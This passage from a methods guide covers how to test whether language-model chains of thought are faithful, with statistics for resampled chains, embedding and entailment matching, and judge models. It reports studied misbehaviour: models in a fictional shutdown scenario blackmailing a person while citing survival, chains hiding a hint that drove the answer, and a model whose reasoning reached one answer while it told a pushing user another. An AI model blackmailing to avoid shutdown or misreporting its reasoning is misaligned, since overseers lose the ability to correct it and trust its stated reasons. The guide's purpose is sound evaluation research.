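| 10 | 100 | 9.2 |

By the formula alone, the best plan is to sample one chain for each of as many questions as possible. But one chain per question gives no estimate of how much chains vary within a question. Questions also take more work to add than chains, because each needs a valid relevant edit and a matching irrelevant one, and many questions do not allow a valid relevant edit. A tester with only 100 usable questions can still improve the estimate by sampling five or ten chains for each, but beyond that, adding questions is a better use of effort.

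The balance changes when the tester compares the two edits on the same questions. For each question, the tester subtracts the match rate after the relevant edit from the match rate after the irrelevant edit, then averages the differences. Questions whose chains vary a lot tend to score low after both edits, so the subtraction removes part of the variance between questions.

Wang measured the effect of such pairing for models that answered the same questions. After pairing, sampling answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging over more samples helped considerably. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, combining pairing with averaging lowered the smallest detectable difference between two models from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. These tests measured correctness, and the results may differ for edits to evidence. If an edit has a large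 effect for obscure facts and none for famous ones, the differences will still vary a lot between questions, and sampling more chains will help less.

### Intervals that respect the grouping

Fifty questions with 20 chains each give 1,000 chains, but not 1,000 independent observations. If a question is easy to answer in only one way, nearly all of its chains will match. Miller warns that a standard error computed from all the pooled answers is wrong for this reason. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a standard correction from survey sampling, the design effect:

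DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between questions. In Miller's example it is 1/3, so with 20 chains per question the design effect is about 7.3. The 1,000 chains then give about as much precision as 136 independent ones.

The tester can get an interval with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole questions. A computer draws 50 questions at random from the 50 in the test, allowing repeats, and takes all the chains for each. It then recomputes the score and repeats the process several thousand times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of these scores. Resampling whole questions also accounts for the regenerated chains for a question all sharing one original chain.

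Questions can form groups too, for example when several come from the same encyclopedia article. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of grouping on scores for mathematics problems made from templates. The standard deviation of a 100-problem score was 2.7 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. With ten templates, nominal 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still short of 95% because ten groups are too few to estimate how much groups differ. The usual minimum is about 50 groups, according to *GYROval*.

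### What 17 matches in 20 can show

For a single question, the regenerated chains are independent draws from one prompt, and the tester can put a Wilson interval around the match rate. If *p* is the observed rate in *n* chains and *z* is 1.96, the 95% limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 17 matches in 20, *p* is 0.85. The centre of the interval is (0.85 + 0.096) / 1.192 = 0.794, and the half-width is 0.154, so the interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.95. For 85 matches in 100, *p* is the same, but the interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.91, which is a little less than half as wide.

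The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of 0.69 to 1.01 when 17 of 20 chains match, which includes impossible values above 1. If all 20 match, its interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.84 to 1. Qiu cites work by Bowyer and colleagues showing that intervals from the familiar formula are unreliable for tests with a few hundred items or fewer.

In the invented Lindgren results, the difference between 17 and 18 matches could easily be due to chance. Even 13 matches in 20 after the relevant edit would give an interval of 0.43 to 0.82, which overlaps widely with the interval for 17. With 20 chains on one question, we can detect only a large effect. The interval also applies only to that question and that original chain. If the 85 matches in 100 came from five questions with 20 chains each, the interval of 0.77 to 0.91 would be too narrow.

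### Resampling from one sentence onward

Repeated sampling can also show which parts of a chain matter. Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one chain that reached the right answer and one that did not. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences. To measure the effect of a sentence Sᵢ, they followed these steps:

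1. Keep the prompt and the chain up to the sentence before Sᵢ. Let the model continue to an answer 100 times. Each continuation begins with a replacement sentence, Tᵢ.
2. Keep Sᵢ as well, and let the model continue from there 100 times.
3. Among the continuations without Sᵢ, keep only those where Tᵢ differs from it in meaning, which here means an embedding similarity below 0.8.
4. Compare the distribution of answers in those continuations with the distribution when Sᵢ stays in place.

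The result is a number for each sentence:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

A′ is the answer after a replacement, A is the answer with the sentence kept, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For each possible answer, it multiplies the probability after replacement by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the one with the sentence kept, and adds the results. It is zero if the distributions are the same. Suppose the model answers "19" 80% of the time and "20" 20% of the time with the sentence kept, but 40% and 60% of the time after the replacement. The divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

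The filter in step 3 is needed because the model often replaces a sentence with another that means the same. The answers then stay the same too, so an important sentence can seem to have no effect. But few continuations may pass the filter, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. At first, the chain was leading to the wrong answer, 20. The share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19, fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model switched to converting the number to decimal. An older method, which interrupts the chain and makes the model answer immediately, did not detect the importance of this sentence because the model had not yet done the calculation that the sentence introduced. Across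 the 20 chains, sentences in which the model planned or expressed doubt had more effect on the answer than sentences in which it calculated.

A model may also drop an idea at one point and bring it up again later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by resampling repeatedly. After each resample they look for the sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If it is similar enough, they resample from there, and they continue until the idea no longer returns. The number of rounds is the sentence's "resilience". They then compute importance as before, but only from continuations in which the idea never reappears:

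importance⁺⁺(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model learns that a company is about to shut it down and that it can blackmail the person responsible. Four models wrote sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" before blackmailing the person. These sentences disappeared after one to four rounds, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan were more important. Someone who read only one chain could easily have taken the talk of survival for the motive.

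Macar and colleagues also found that replacement sentences written by hand or copied from other chains changed the rate of blackmail little, while sentences resampled from the model at that point in the chain changed it much more. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. A small effect from a handwritten edit may therefore mean only that the model ignored a sentence that did not fit.

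In these experiments the prompt stays fixed and only the chain varies, so they measure the influence of a sentence in the chain, not of the evidence. A test that edits the evidence can use the same method by comparing the distribution of answers from the original context with the distribution from the altered one.

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues did change the prompt. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more frequent. For each question, they picked a chain that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the opening sentences of that chain and sampled 100 continuations. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they supplied more of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual. Across all their chains, the word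 "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint, a shift that nobody could detect by comparing one chain with another.

### At least one chain in k

The scores so far are averages over chains, and an average predicts what a person who reads one randomly chosen chain will find. Zaman and Srivastava propose a different measure, faithful@k, which is the probability that at least one of *k* chains is faithful by a given criterion. Their criterion is whether a chain acknowledges the influence of a hint in the prompt. For one question, let *n* be the number of chains that switch to the hinted answer and *c* the number of those that acknowledge the hint. Then

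faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. The fraction is the probability that none of the *k* chosen chains acknowledges the hint. The published figure is the average over questions.

The two kinds of score can differ greatly. If 10 of 100 chains acknowledge the hint, the average and faithful@1 are both 0.10, but faithful@16 is 0.84. If no chain acknowledges the hint, faithful@*k* is zero for every *k*.

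Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains per question from three small models, using three kinds of hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, gemma-3-4b-it's score came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, while two Llama models' scores rose more slowly and stayed below 0.5. More chains made little difference when the hint was metadata or a pattern of black squares marking the answer. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor's hint as support for their view that a chain that omits a hint may only be incomplete.

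The size of that rise is somewhat uncertain because another language model judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint. In a check against 100 human labels, it wrongly reported an acknowledgement in 11% of the cases where people found none. If these errors were independent, the chance of at least one false report among 16 chains would be about 84%, even if no chain acknowledged the hint. The flat results for metadata and black squares suggest that the judge's error rate was lower for those hints. But a chain that mentions the professor without giving the opinion any weight may be easier to misjudge than one that never mentions a hint.

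Even with a perfect judge, a high faithful@16 would not help someone who sees only one chain. The relevant figure for that reader is faithful@1, the ordinary average.

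## Deciding whether two chains match

The tester needs a rule for deciding which of the original and regenerated chains match. Reading every chain takes a long time, so testers often convert the chains to embeddings and count two chains as matching if their embeddings are similar enough. This method distinguishes different ways of solving a problem fairly well but is bad at detecting a single changed fact, which is often the only difference a relevant edit should produce.

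### Cosine similarity and the consistency score

The embedding model that Bogdan and colleagues used turns each text into 384 numbers. For two such lists, a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of entries in the same position, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's entries. For the short lists a = (1, 2) and b = (2, 1), a · b is 4 and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are both √5, so the similarity is 4/5 = 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

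Let r₀ be the original chain, r₁ to rₙ the regenerated chains, e(r) the embedding of chain r, and τ the similarity cut-off. The consistency score is

C = (number of chains rᵢ with cos(e(r₀), e(rᵢ)) ≥ τ) / n

This is a generic form of the score, and published methods use its components for other purposes. Bogdan and colleagues apply a cut-off to single sentences, as do Macar and colleagues. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses a cut-off to decide when the openings of two chains have reached the same point in the reasoning. Knappe, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Self-Consistency*, embed whole chains and choose among a model's sampled answers by a weighted vote, giving more weight to answers whose chains resemble the others. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, embed whole chains during training to reward a model for finding varied solutions.

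| Method | Texts compared | Embedding model | Samples | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | A sentence and its replacement | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 100 per sentence | 0.8 (the median) |
| Macar and colleagues | A sentence and its replacement | bert-large-nli-stsb-mean-tokens | 100 per sentence | The median |
| *Stochastic CHAOS* | Openings of two chains | A sentence encoder such as SBERT | Several per problem | 0.85 to 0.90 |
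| Knappe and colleagues | Whole chains | SciBERT or RoBERTa | Several per question | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Whole chains | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 64 per problem | None |

A tester who reuses one of these set-ups should check how much text the embedding model can process. Bogdan and colleagues' model has a limit of 256 tokens, which is enough for a sentence. Their chains averaged 4,208 tokens, so the model would embed only the first 6% of an average chain, where a reasoning model often just restates the problem. Two chains could differ completely after that point without affecting the score.

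### Choosing the cut-off

A fixed cosine-similarity cut-off such as 0.80 is easy to report, but its meaning depends on the embedding model and the texts. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined nine pieces of software that decide by cosine similarity and found cut-offs from 0.30 to 0.95. Even for a single embedding model, the best cut-off in its tests typically differed by about 0.26 between pairs of texts that shared many words and pairs that shared few.

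A small difference in the cut-off can change whether two chains match. Zhou and colleagues had a language model reword 300 solutions to mathematics problems while keeping every step. The average similarity between a solution and its rewording was 0.834, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same problem. A cut-off of 0.80 lies between these averages, but at 0.85, the lower end of the range in *Stochastic CHAOS*, a rewording of average similarity would not match its original.

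Using the median similarity as the cut-off avoids this dependence on the embedding model. This suited Bogdan and colleagues, who wanted to split replacement sentences into a more similar half and a less similar half. A consistency score, however, depends on which pairs are used to calculate the median. If the tester uses the same chains that the score describes, about half of them will match whatever the edit did. Using chains from the unaltered evidence instead sets the baseline score at about 50%. A score of 50% after an edit then means that nothing changed, though most readers would take it for a large effect.

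A better option is to set the cut-off from baseline similarity. The tester samples extra chains from the unaltered evidence and picks the similarity score that, say, 95% of them reach. The baseline score should come from different chains, because 95% of the extra ones will match automatically. Twenty extra chains are too few, since the lowest one or two would determine the cut-off.

Calibration controls how often an unaffected chain fails to match, but to measure how often an affected chain matches anyway, the tester needs pairs of chains known to be different. The easiest way to make such a pair is to copy the original chain and change the fact by hand, so that the Lindgren chain gives Norway instead of Sweden. If the copy still scores above the cut-off, the score cannot detect that change, however many chains the tester samples.

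### Subtracting the baseline

The baseline-adjusted difference is the score after the irrelevant edit minus the score after the relevant one:

Δ = C_irrelevant − C_relevant

The irrelevant edit is the reference because harmless edits can also change results. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) reports that the weakest changes to a question, which should not affect the answer, often flipped more than 20% of answers. The score without any edit is still worth reporting because it shows how much the irrelevant edit alone changed the result.

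A permutation test shows whether Δ is larger than chance would produce. With 20 chains after each edit, it works like this:

1. Set the original chain aside as the fixed point of comparison, and pool the other 40 chains.
2. Deal the 40 chains at random into two groups of 20, and compute Δ for these groups.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Count the shuffles in which Δ is at least as far from zero as the real value. Call this number *b*. The p-value is (1 + b) / (1 + 10,000).

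If the two edits have the same effect, the labels on the chains are interchangeable, so the real Δ should be similar to a typical Δ computed after shuffling the labels. With several questions, the tester shuffles the labels within each question and averages the differences. For a single question, Fisher's exact test gives the same answer without random shuffling, because it counts every way of dividing the matches between the two edits.

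The same test works without a cut-off. Instead of Δ, the tester computes the average similarity of chains from the same context minus the average similarity of chains from different contexts. This can pick up a small but consistent shift that a cut-off hides. It shows only that the two sets of chains differ, so the tester still has to find out how they differ.

### The Lindgren chains at a cut-off of 0.80

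The following counts are invented, like the earlier ones for this example. At a cut-off of 0.80, 19 of 20 chains match the original chain when nothing has changed, 19 of 20 match after the irrelevant edit, and 17 of 20 match after the relevant edit.

The baseline-adjusted difference is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.6, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 60% of the time. The p-value would drop below 0.05 only if the number of matches after the relevant edit fell to 13. A tester who stopped here would report that the reasoning was 85% consistent and the edit had no detectable effect.

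Reading the last 20 chains gives a very different result:

| What the chain does | Chains | Matches at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to Norway and answers Norway | 14 | 13 |
| Keeps Sweden without comment | 3 | 3 |
| Reports the conflict and keeps Sweden | 2 | 0 |
| Reasons to Norway but answers Sweden | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 17 |

In 15 of the 20 chains, the reasoning now leads to Norway. If it leads to Sweden in all 20 chains after the irrelevant edit, Fisher's test on 15 against 0 gives a p-value below one in a million. The chains and the test are the same as before, but the tester has counted chains by country instead of counting similar texts.

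Changing the country, like changing the year in the bridge example, doesn't lower the similarity much because it alters so little of the text. The two chains that explain the conflict fall below the cut-off because the explanation adds sentences. The three chains that don't use the altered passage all match, and so does the one whose answer contradicts its own reasoning.

### How well embeddings track reasoning

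Frias's audit suggests that this example is realistic. One of the audited programs checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning, and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias ran it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarms, because the lowest similarity was 0.832. In one case, an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness became an instruction to administer it, and the similarity was 0.9608. The program also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, which scored between 0.869 and 0.993. The two ranges overlap so much that moving the cut-off would hardly have helped.

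Frias attributes this to how people edit. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly every word. To separate the effect of meaning from the effect of wording, Frias built 80 pairs of texts covering every combination of same or different meaning and high or low word overlap. The audit then computed AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a random pair of one kind above a random pair of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Nine embedding set-ups distinguished high from low word overlap almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.975 or above, but scored between 0.440 and 0.815 when distinguishing same from different meaning.

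Some embeddings carry information about meaning. When a reversal and a paraphrase shared equally many words with the original, the two best set-ups told them apart with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. But in a real set of chains the amount of shared wording varies, and a single cut-off cannot allow for that. Changes of quantity were among the hardest for the audited program, with AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.07 on two sets of texts, meaning that it usually rated the altered instruction as more similar to the original than a faithful rewrite. Tests that edit a date or an amount may therefore be unreliable if they compare chains this way.

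The audit is small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording in each of two tasks, and labels from one annotator. It also uses short instructions instead of chains of thought. One changed word is an even smaller part of a long chain, which should make the problem worse. But a changed fact early in a long chain may lead to many later differences, which an embedding could reflect.

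In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how well embeddings find similar reasoning traces. They ran a system of several cooperating language models five times on each of nine questions, and annotators confirmed that the five traces for each question were similar in meaning. The researchers then searched for similar traces with two embedding models. The first ten results contained 13.3% of the similar traces for one model and 22.2% for the other (a measure called recall at 10).

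These figures are so low that they are hard to interpret. If each trace served as a query against the other 44, picking ten at random would find 22.7% of the similar ones on average. One embedding model would then be no better than chance and the other clearly worse. Something else about the search probably lowered the figures, such as a larger collection of traces or the way the models handled long text. The result is a reason to check an embedding model before using it, but weak evidence about embeddings in general.

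Zhou and colleagues report a more favourable result for cosine similarity. They took 60 competition mathematics problems with 64 solutions each and selected pairs of solutions from the most and least similar thirds by cosine. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged whether the two solutions in each pair used the same mathematical approach, and it agreed with the cosine ranking on 83.9% of the pairs. Agreement ranged from 75.0% for solutions under 3,000 tokens to 92.2% for those over 6,000.

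This supports using embeddings on long chains to check whether the model took a different route. It gives less support for using them in a consistency score, because Zhou and colleagues left out the middle third, where a cut-off is most likely to make mistakes, and asked about the approach rather than the facts. A chain that reasons to Norway and one that reasons to Sweden take the same approach, so a judge could correctly call them a match. Knappe and colleagues also say that their method favours broad similarity over subtle variations, and warn that it may fail to distinguish short texts.

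### Word overlap

A simpler measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. Jain and Vedam apply the same ratio to lists of passages. The original Lindgren chain has 17 distinct words. Replacing "Sweden" with "Norway" leaves 16 shared words out of 18, for an index of 0.89. The faithful rewording "Astrid Lindgren wrote the novel, and she was born in Sweden, so the answer is Sweden" shares only 7 of the 24 distinct words in the two texts, for an index of 0.29.

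In Frias's texts, natural reversals had an average index of about 0.72 and faithful restatements about 0.06, the opposite of what a measure of agreement should show. Frias also combined word overlap and cosine similarity in a single rule. The rule's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faithful and altered texts) was 0.750 on the texts available during development, but only 0.533 on texts from a separate writing session.

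Listing the words that differ between two chains is more useful than reducing the difference to a number. The list would show "Sweden" and "Norway", for example. This works when the chains follow nearly the same template, but when the model words its reasoning freely, the difference that matters is hard to find among dozens of harmless ones.

### Entailment checks

An entailment classifier is a model that estimates whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. "Lindgren was born in Norway" shares most of its words with "Lindgren was born in Sweden", but a good classifier should label them contradictory.

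*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) applies this to chains. Its method, RACE, first shortens each chain to its essential steps. It then takes every step of a main chain and averages the probability that the sampled chains contradict it:

S = Σⱼ wⱼ × (1/N) Σᵢ δ(step j, chain i)

Here δ is the probability of contradiction, N is the number of sampled chains and wⱼ is the importance of step j. A high value means low consistency. The term for each step is more informative than the total. In the Lindgren example, the birthplace step should have a high value after the relevant edit, and the author step should have a low one.

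RACE treats contradictions between chains as a warning sign of hallucination, which makes sense when every chain comes from the same prompt. But after a relevant edit, the tester hopes to see a contradiction at the birthplace step. RACE can therefore locate a change, but the tester has to decide whether that change was correct.

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) divides each chain into single claims and checks entailment in both directions. The distance between claims c and c′ is

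d(c, c′) = 1 − ½ [p(c entails c′) + p(c′ entails c)]

Two claims with the same meaning have a distance near 0, and contradictory or unrelated claims have a distance near 1. A program pairs the claims of two chains in order, sums the distances between them, adds 1 for each claim without a partner, and divides the total by the length of the longer chain. According to the paper, this extra work is needed because cosine similarity can place contradictory claims close together.

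The claims in the Lindgren chain are the author, the birthplace and the answer. A chain that reasons to Norway has the same author but a different birthplace and answer, so its distance from the original is about 2/3. But a chain that gives the birthplace before the author and still answers Sweden also gets about 2/3, because pairing the claims in order leaves two of them without a close match. A tester who expects the order to vary should match claims regardless of position.

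Entailment classifiers also make mistakes on unfamiliar text. Frias replaced cosine similarity with an entailment classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set of instructions but 0.533 on the second. The second set contained only 40 rewrites, so the 95% interval was wide (0.36 to 0.71). The drop is still large enough that a tester should try a classifier on some hand-labelled chains before relying on it.

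### Comparing the facts

The tester has already written down which claim each edit should change. The most direct way to compare chains is to find that claim in every regenerated chain and record its value. For the Lindgren question, a record might contain the author, the birthplace, the source the chain cites for the birthplace, and the final answer. Two chains match at a step if the recorded values are the same, even if the wording differs.

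This gives several scores instead of one. After the relevant edit in the invented example, 15 of the 20 chains changed at the birthplace step and 14 answers changed. One chain therefore gives one country in its reasoning and another in its answer. Comparing its text with the original chain's could not show this mismatch. Han and colleagues also compare the position a chain takes with the position of the answer. The record should also have room for changes the tester did not predict, such as a new author.

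Extracting the facts takes more than a keyword search. A program that searches for "Norway" will find it in the 15 chains that accept Norway as the birthplace, but also in the two that mention Norway only to reject it. Those two chains give one birthplace according to the passage and another according to the model's memory, and the tester has to record the two birthplaces separately. The tester can read a small number of chains by hand, but would usually ask another language model to extract the facts from a larger set.

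### Judge models

The reliability of such a judge depends heavily on the question it is asked. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started with 450 mathematics solutions in which people had approved every step. A language model then replaced one step from the middle of each solution with a plausible but illogical version. Three judge models did two tasks. In one, they saw a single step and everything before it, and decided whether the step followed. In the other, they saw the whole solution and had to find the bad step, if there was one. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the unaltered solutions to count false alarms.

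| Judge | Bad step caught when shown | False alarms on good steps | Bad step located in full solution | False alarms on good solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The judges did much better when they were told which step to check. Even o4-mini would report an error in about eight of 20 sound solutions when it had to read them in full. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most bad steps in the first task, but partly because it flagged so many steps overall.

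These judges detected small factual changes fairly easily, although embeddings handle them badly. o4-mini caught 93.1% of bad steps that differed from the original only in a number. It did worst on moderate rewrites, catching 81.1%.

Mittal and Arike also deleted steps and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference rating of 2.17. The reference came from GPT-4.1, which could see the deleted steps, so it is not a human standard. But the judges clearly had trouble noticing that steps were missing. If a regenerated chain no longer includes the source for the birthplace, a judge that reads only that chain may not notice the omission.

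These judges date from 2025 and were tested on mathematical material, so the error rates will differ for newer models and for questions about passages. The advantage of a narrow question should carry over. "What country does this chain give as the author's birthplace, and according to which source?" is a better prompt than "Do these chains reason in the same way?" *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed an object from a picture and asked a small judge model only whether either of two explanations mentioned the object. People checked 141 of these examples and found the judge was right in 130 (92.2%).

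When a judge compares two chains, their order may affect the verdict. In a separate analysis of solution strategies, Zhou and colleagues had their judge rate each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs that got the same verdict both times. This removes unstable verdicts, but it may also remove the hardest pairs, so the tester should report how many pairs were dropped.

Even careful classifiers can disagree because they apply different standards. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer. The cases came from 12 open models. Young then used three methods to decide whether each chain acknowledged the hint:

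- A set of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the chains.
- The same patterns, followed by a vote of three language models on the chains without a match, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The gap was widest for hints in which someone such as a professor suggests an answer. The patterns with the vote counted 97.3% of these chains as acknowledging the hint, and Claude counted 53.9%. Only the first method found an acknowledgement in 883 chains, and only Claude did in 2. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of the chains, but at these rates they would agree on 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

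Much of this disagreement is about whether a chain only has to mention the suggestion or has to depend on it. One typical chain mentions that the professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and says that it also arrives at B. The patterns detect the mention, but Claude checked whether the answer depended on the suggestion and found an independent argument. Young considers both readings defensible and has no human labels that could settle the matter. Switching from the patterns with the vote to Claude also moved Qwen3.5-27B from first to seventh among the 12 models, and OLMo-3.1-32B from ninth to third.

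Judges can also disagree about whether two chains match. Suppose a regenerated chain mentions that passage B gives Norway, but then states that Lindgren was Swedish and answers Sweden. One judge may call this a match because the conclusion is the same, and another may call it a change because the chain mentions new evidence. The tester needs to specify in the judge's instructions how to classify such cases, and should publish those instructions with the score. Young recommends using at least two classifiers and reporting the range of results. A hand-labelled sample is also worth adding, because two classifiers can make the same mistake. The sample needn't be very large. If 130 of 141 verdicts are correct, the 95% interval for the judge's accuracy is about 87% to 96%.

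## What happens when the model reasons again

When the prompt changes and a model reasons again, its chain of thought and its answer do not always change together. The model can give opposite answers after nearly the same chain, abandon an answer that its chain still supports, or state different facts and keep the same answer.

### Opposite answers after similar chains

Jeripity Venkata used 200 questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions that records how often people view each subject's Wikipedia page. Half are about the most-viewed subjects and half about the least-viewed. Each question has a document that names a wrong answer of the right type, such as another real director. The experiment used six models but counts them as eight, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran both with and without internal reasoning. The other four were GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek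 V3 and DeepSeek R1.

The comparison of chains uses only the obscure half of the questions, in the two framings already described. In one, the user cites the false document after the model has answered. In the other, a single message asks the model to answer from its own knowledge and warns that the document may contain errors. In both, the model writes its reasoning, rates its confidence from 1 to 5 and then answers.

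Jeripity Venkata looked for pairs of responses in which a model accepted the document in one framing and rejected it in the other. This happened in 71 pairs, or 19.6% of the roughly 360 available. There could have been 800 pairs, but the analysis left out every response that matched neither the true answer nor the document's.

Jeripity Venkata deleted phrases such as "you mentioned", "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before computing cosine similarities, because they would differ between the framings regardless of the model's decision.

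| Chains compared | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Same question, opposite answers | 0.784 |
| Same question, same answer | 0.817 |
| Different questions (500 random pairs) | 0.140 |

Chains with opposite answers were 96% as similar as chains with identical answers. The difference of 0.033 is probably not due to chance (p = 0.010), but it is only about a third of a standard deviation. A measure based on shared word sequences gave a slightly larger effect. The similarity between chains for different questions is a very weak baseline, because any two chains about the same person will repeat the same name and biography. Embeddings also change little when a single fact changes, so chains with a similarity of 0.784 could still contain really different arguments.

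One of the pairs concerns the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the false document calls a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without internal reasoning, wrote both times that he is a Japanese astronomer and guitar teacher known for Comet Ikeya-Seki of 1965. In the conversation, it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who is a politician, and accepted the document's answer. When instructed to use its own knowledge, it wrote that the claim did not fit that knowledge, and rejected the document's answer. Its confidence was 4 both times, and the similarity between the two chains was 0.916.

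GPT-4o was the only model whose chains reliably changed along with its answers. Chains in its 12 opposite-answer pairs were less similar to each other than chains in its same-answer pairs, by 0.132 (95% interval 0.077 to 0.188). Jeripity Venkata read five of the opposite-answer pairs. In the conversation, GPT-4o stated specific facts, such as a birthplace in Hattfjelldal, Norway, but in the other framing it wrote that it had no specific knowledge. The other models contributed between 3 and 13 pairs each, too few for firm conclusions about any one of them. DeepSeek R1's interval, based on three pairs, runs from a 0.19 fall in similarity to a 0.08 rise.

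Three of the models return their internal reasoning separately from the explanation they write for the user. Across their 23 pairs with opposite answers, mean similarity was 0.709 between the internal texts and 0.787 between the explanations (p = 0.033). Jeripity Venkata infers that the explanations obscure differences in the internal reasoning. Nearly all of the gap came from Gemini's 13 pairs, and Claude's seven pairs showed no gap. The gap could also arise because internal reasoning varies more in wording regardless of the answer.

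The confidence ratings were slightly more informative than the arguments. On obscure questions, models gave somewhat higher ratings when they had known the fact before seeing the document, though this explained only about 2% of the variation. They tended to give lower ratings when they accepted the document. Jeripity Venkata therefore advises people who monitor models to watch the stated confidence rather than the argument. This would work poorly for Claude, which often accepted the document with high confidence even after being warned that it might contain errors.

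### Display or judgement

Jeripity Venkata concludes that a chain of thought mostly displays what the model knows, with a little justification added. The similarities fit that reading, but they fit equally well with a model that weighs the same facts differently in the two framings and so can reach different conclusions.

In the Seki example, the three facts that the chains share don't settle whether to believe the document. That depends on whether the document could be about someone else with the same name, which one chain allows for and the other doesn't. The sentence that bears on the decision is a small part of the text, and deleting phrases such as "based on my knowledge" makes the difference between the chains look even smaller. Those phrases are part of the model's stated reason when it has to choose which source to trust.

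Both framings contain the same false document, so the evidence is the same in each. They differ only in the instruction, the layout of the conversation and whether the model's earlier answer is included. Even a perfectly faithful chain would probably list the same facts both times.

Each model wrote one chain per question in each framing, and most ran at temperature 0. The experiment therefore has no baseline for how similar two chains would be under the same framing. In some of the 71 cases where the answer changed, the model may have been nearly undecided, so that a small effect from the new framing was enough to change it.

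A tester could decide between the two readings by moving the sentence about a namesake into the other chain and letting the model continue. If the model then accepted the document, the sentence would have affected the decision. If it still rejected the document, the argument would look more like display than a reason for the decision. Jeripity Venkata makes no causal claim of this kind and tests only whether chains and decisions are statistically consistent. The 96% figure is good evidence that opposite answers can follow similar texts, but it doesn't show whether the few sentences that differ decided the answer.

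### Correct chains, wrong answers

Jeripity Venkata searched 2,263 responses that followed the false document and confirmed only one in which the chain had rejected it. Such mismatches between chain and answer are much more common when a user keeps challenging a correct answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then pushed back eight times. They expressed doubt, appealed to experts or to general opinion, or suggested a wrong answer, but never supplied new evidence. A judge model read each chain without seeing the question and recorded which answer it reached.

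In one case, the question was where tonsillar tissue is found, and the correct option was C. After the user asked "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B worked through the options again and concluded that the answer was C. It then told the user that the correct answer was D.

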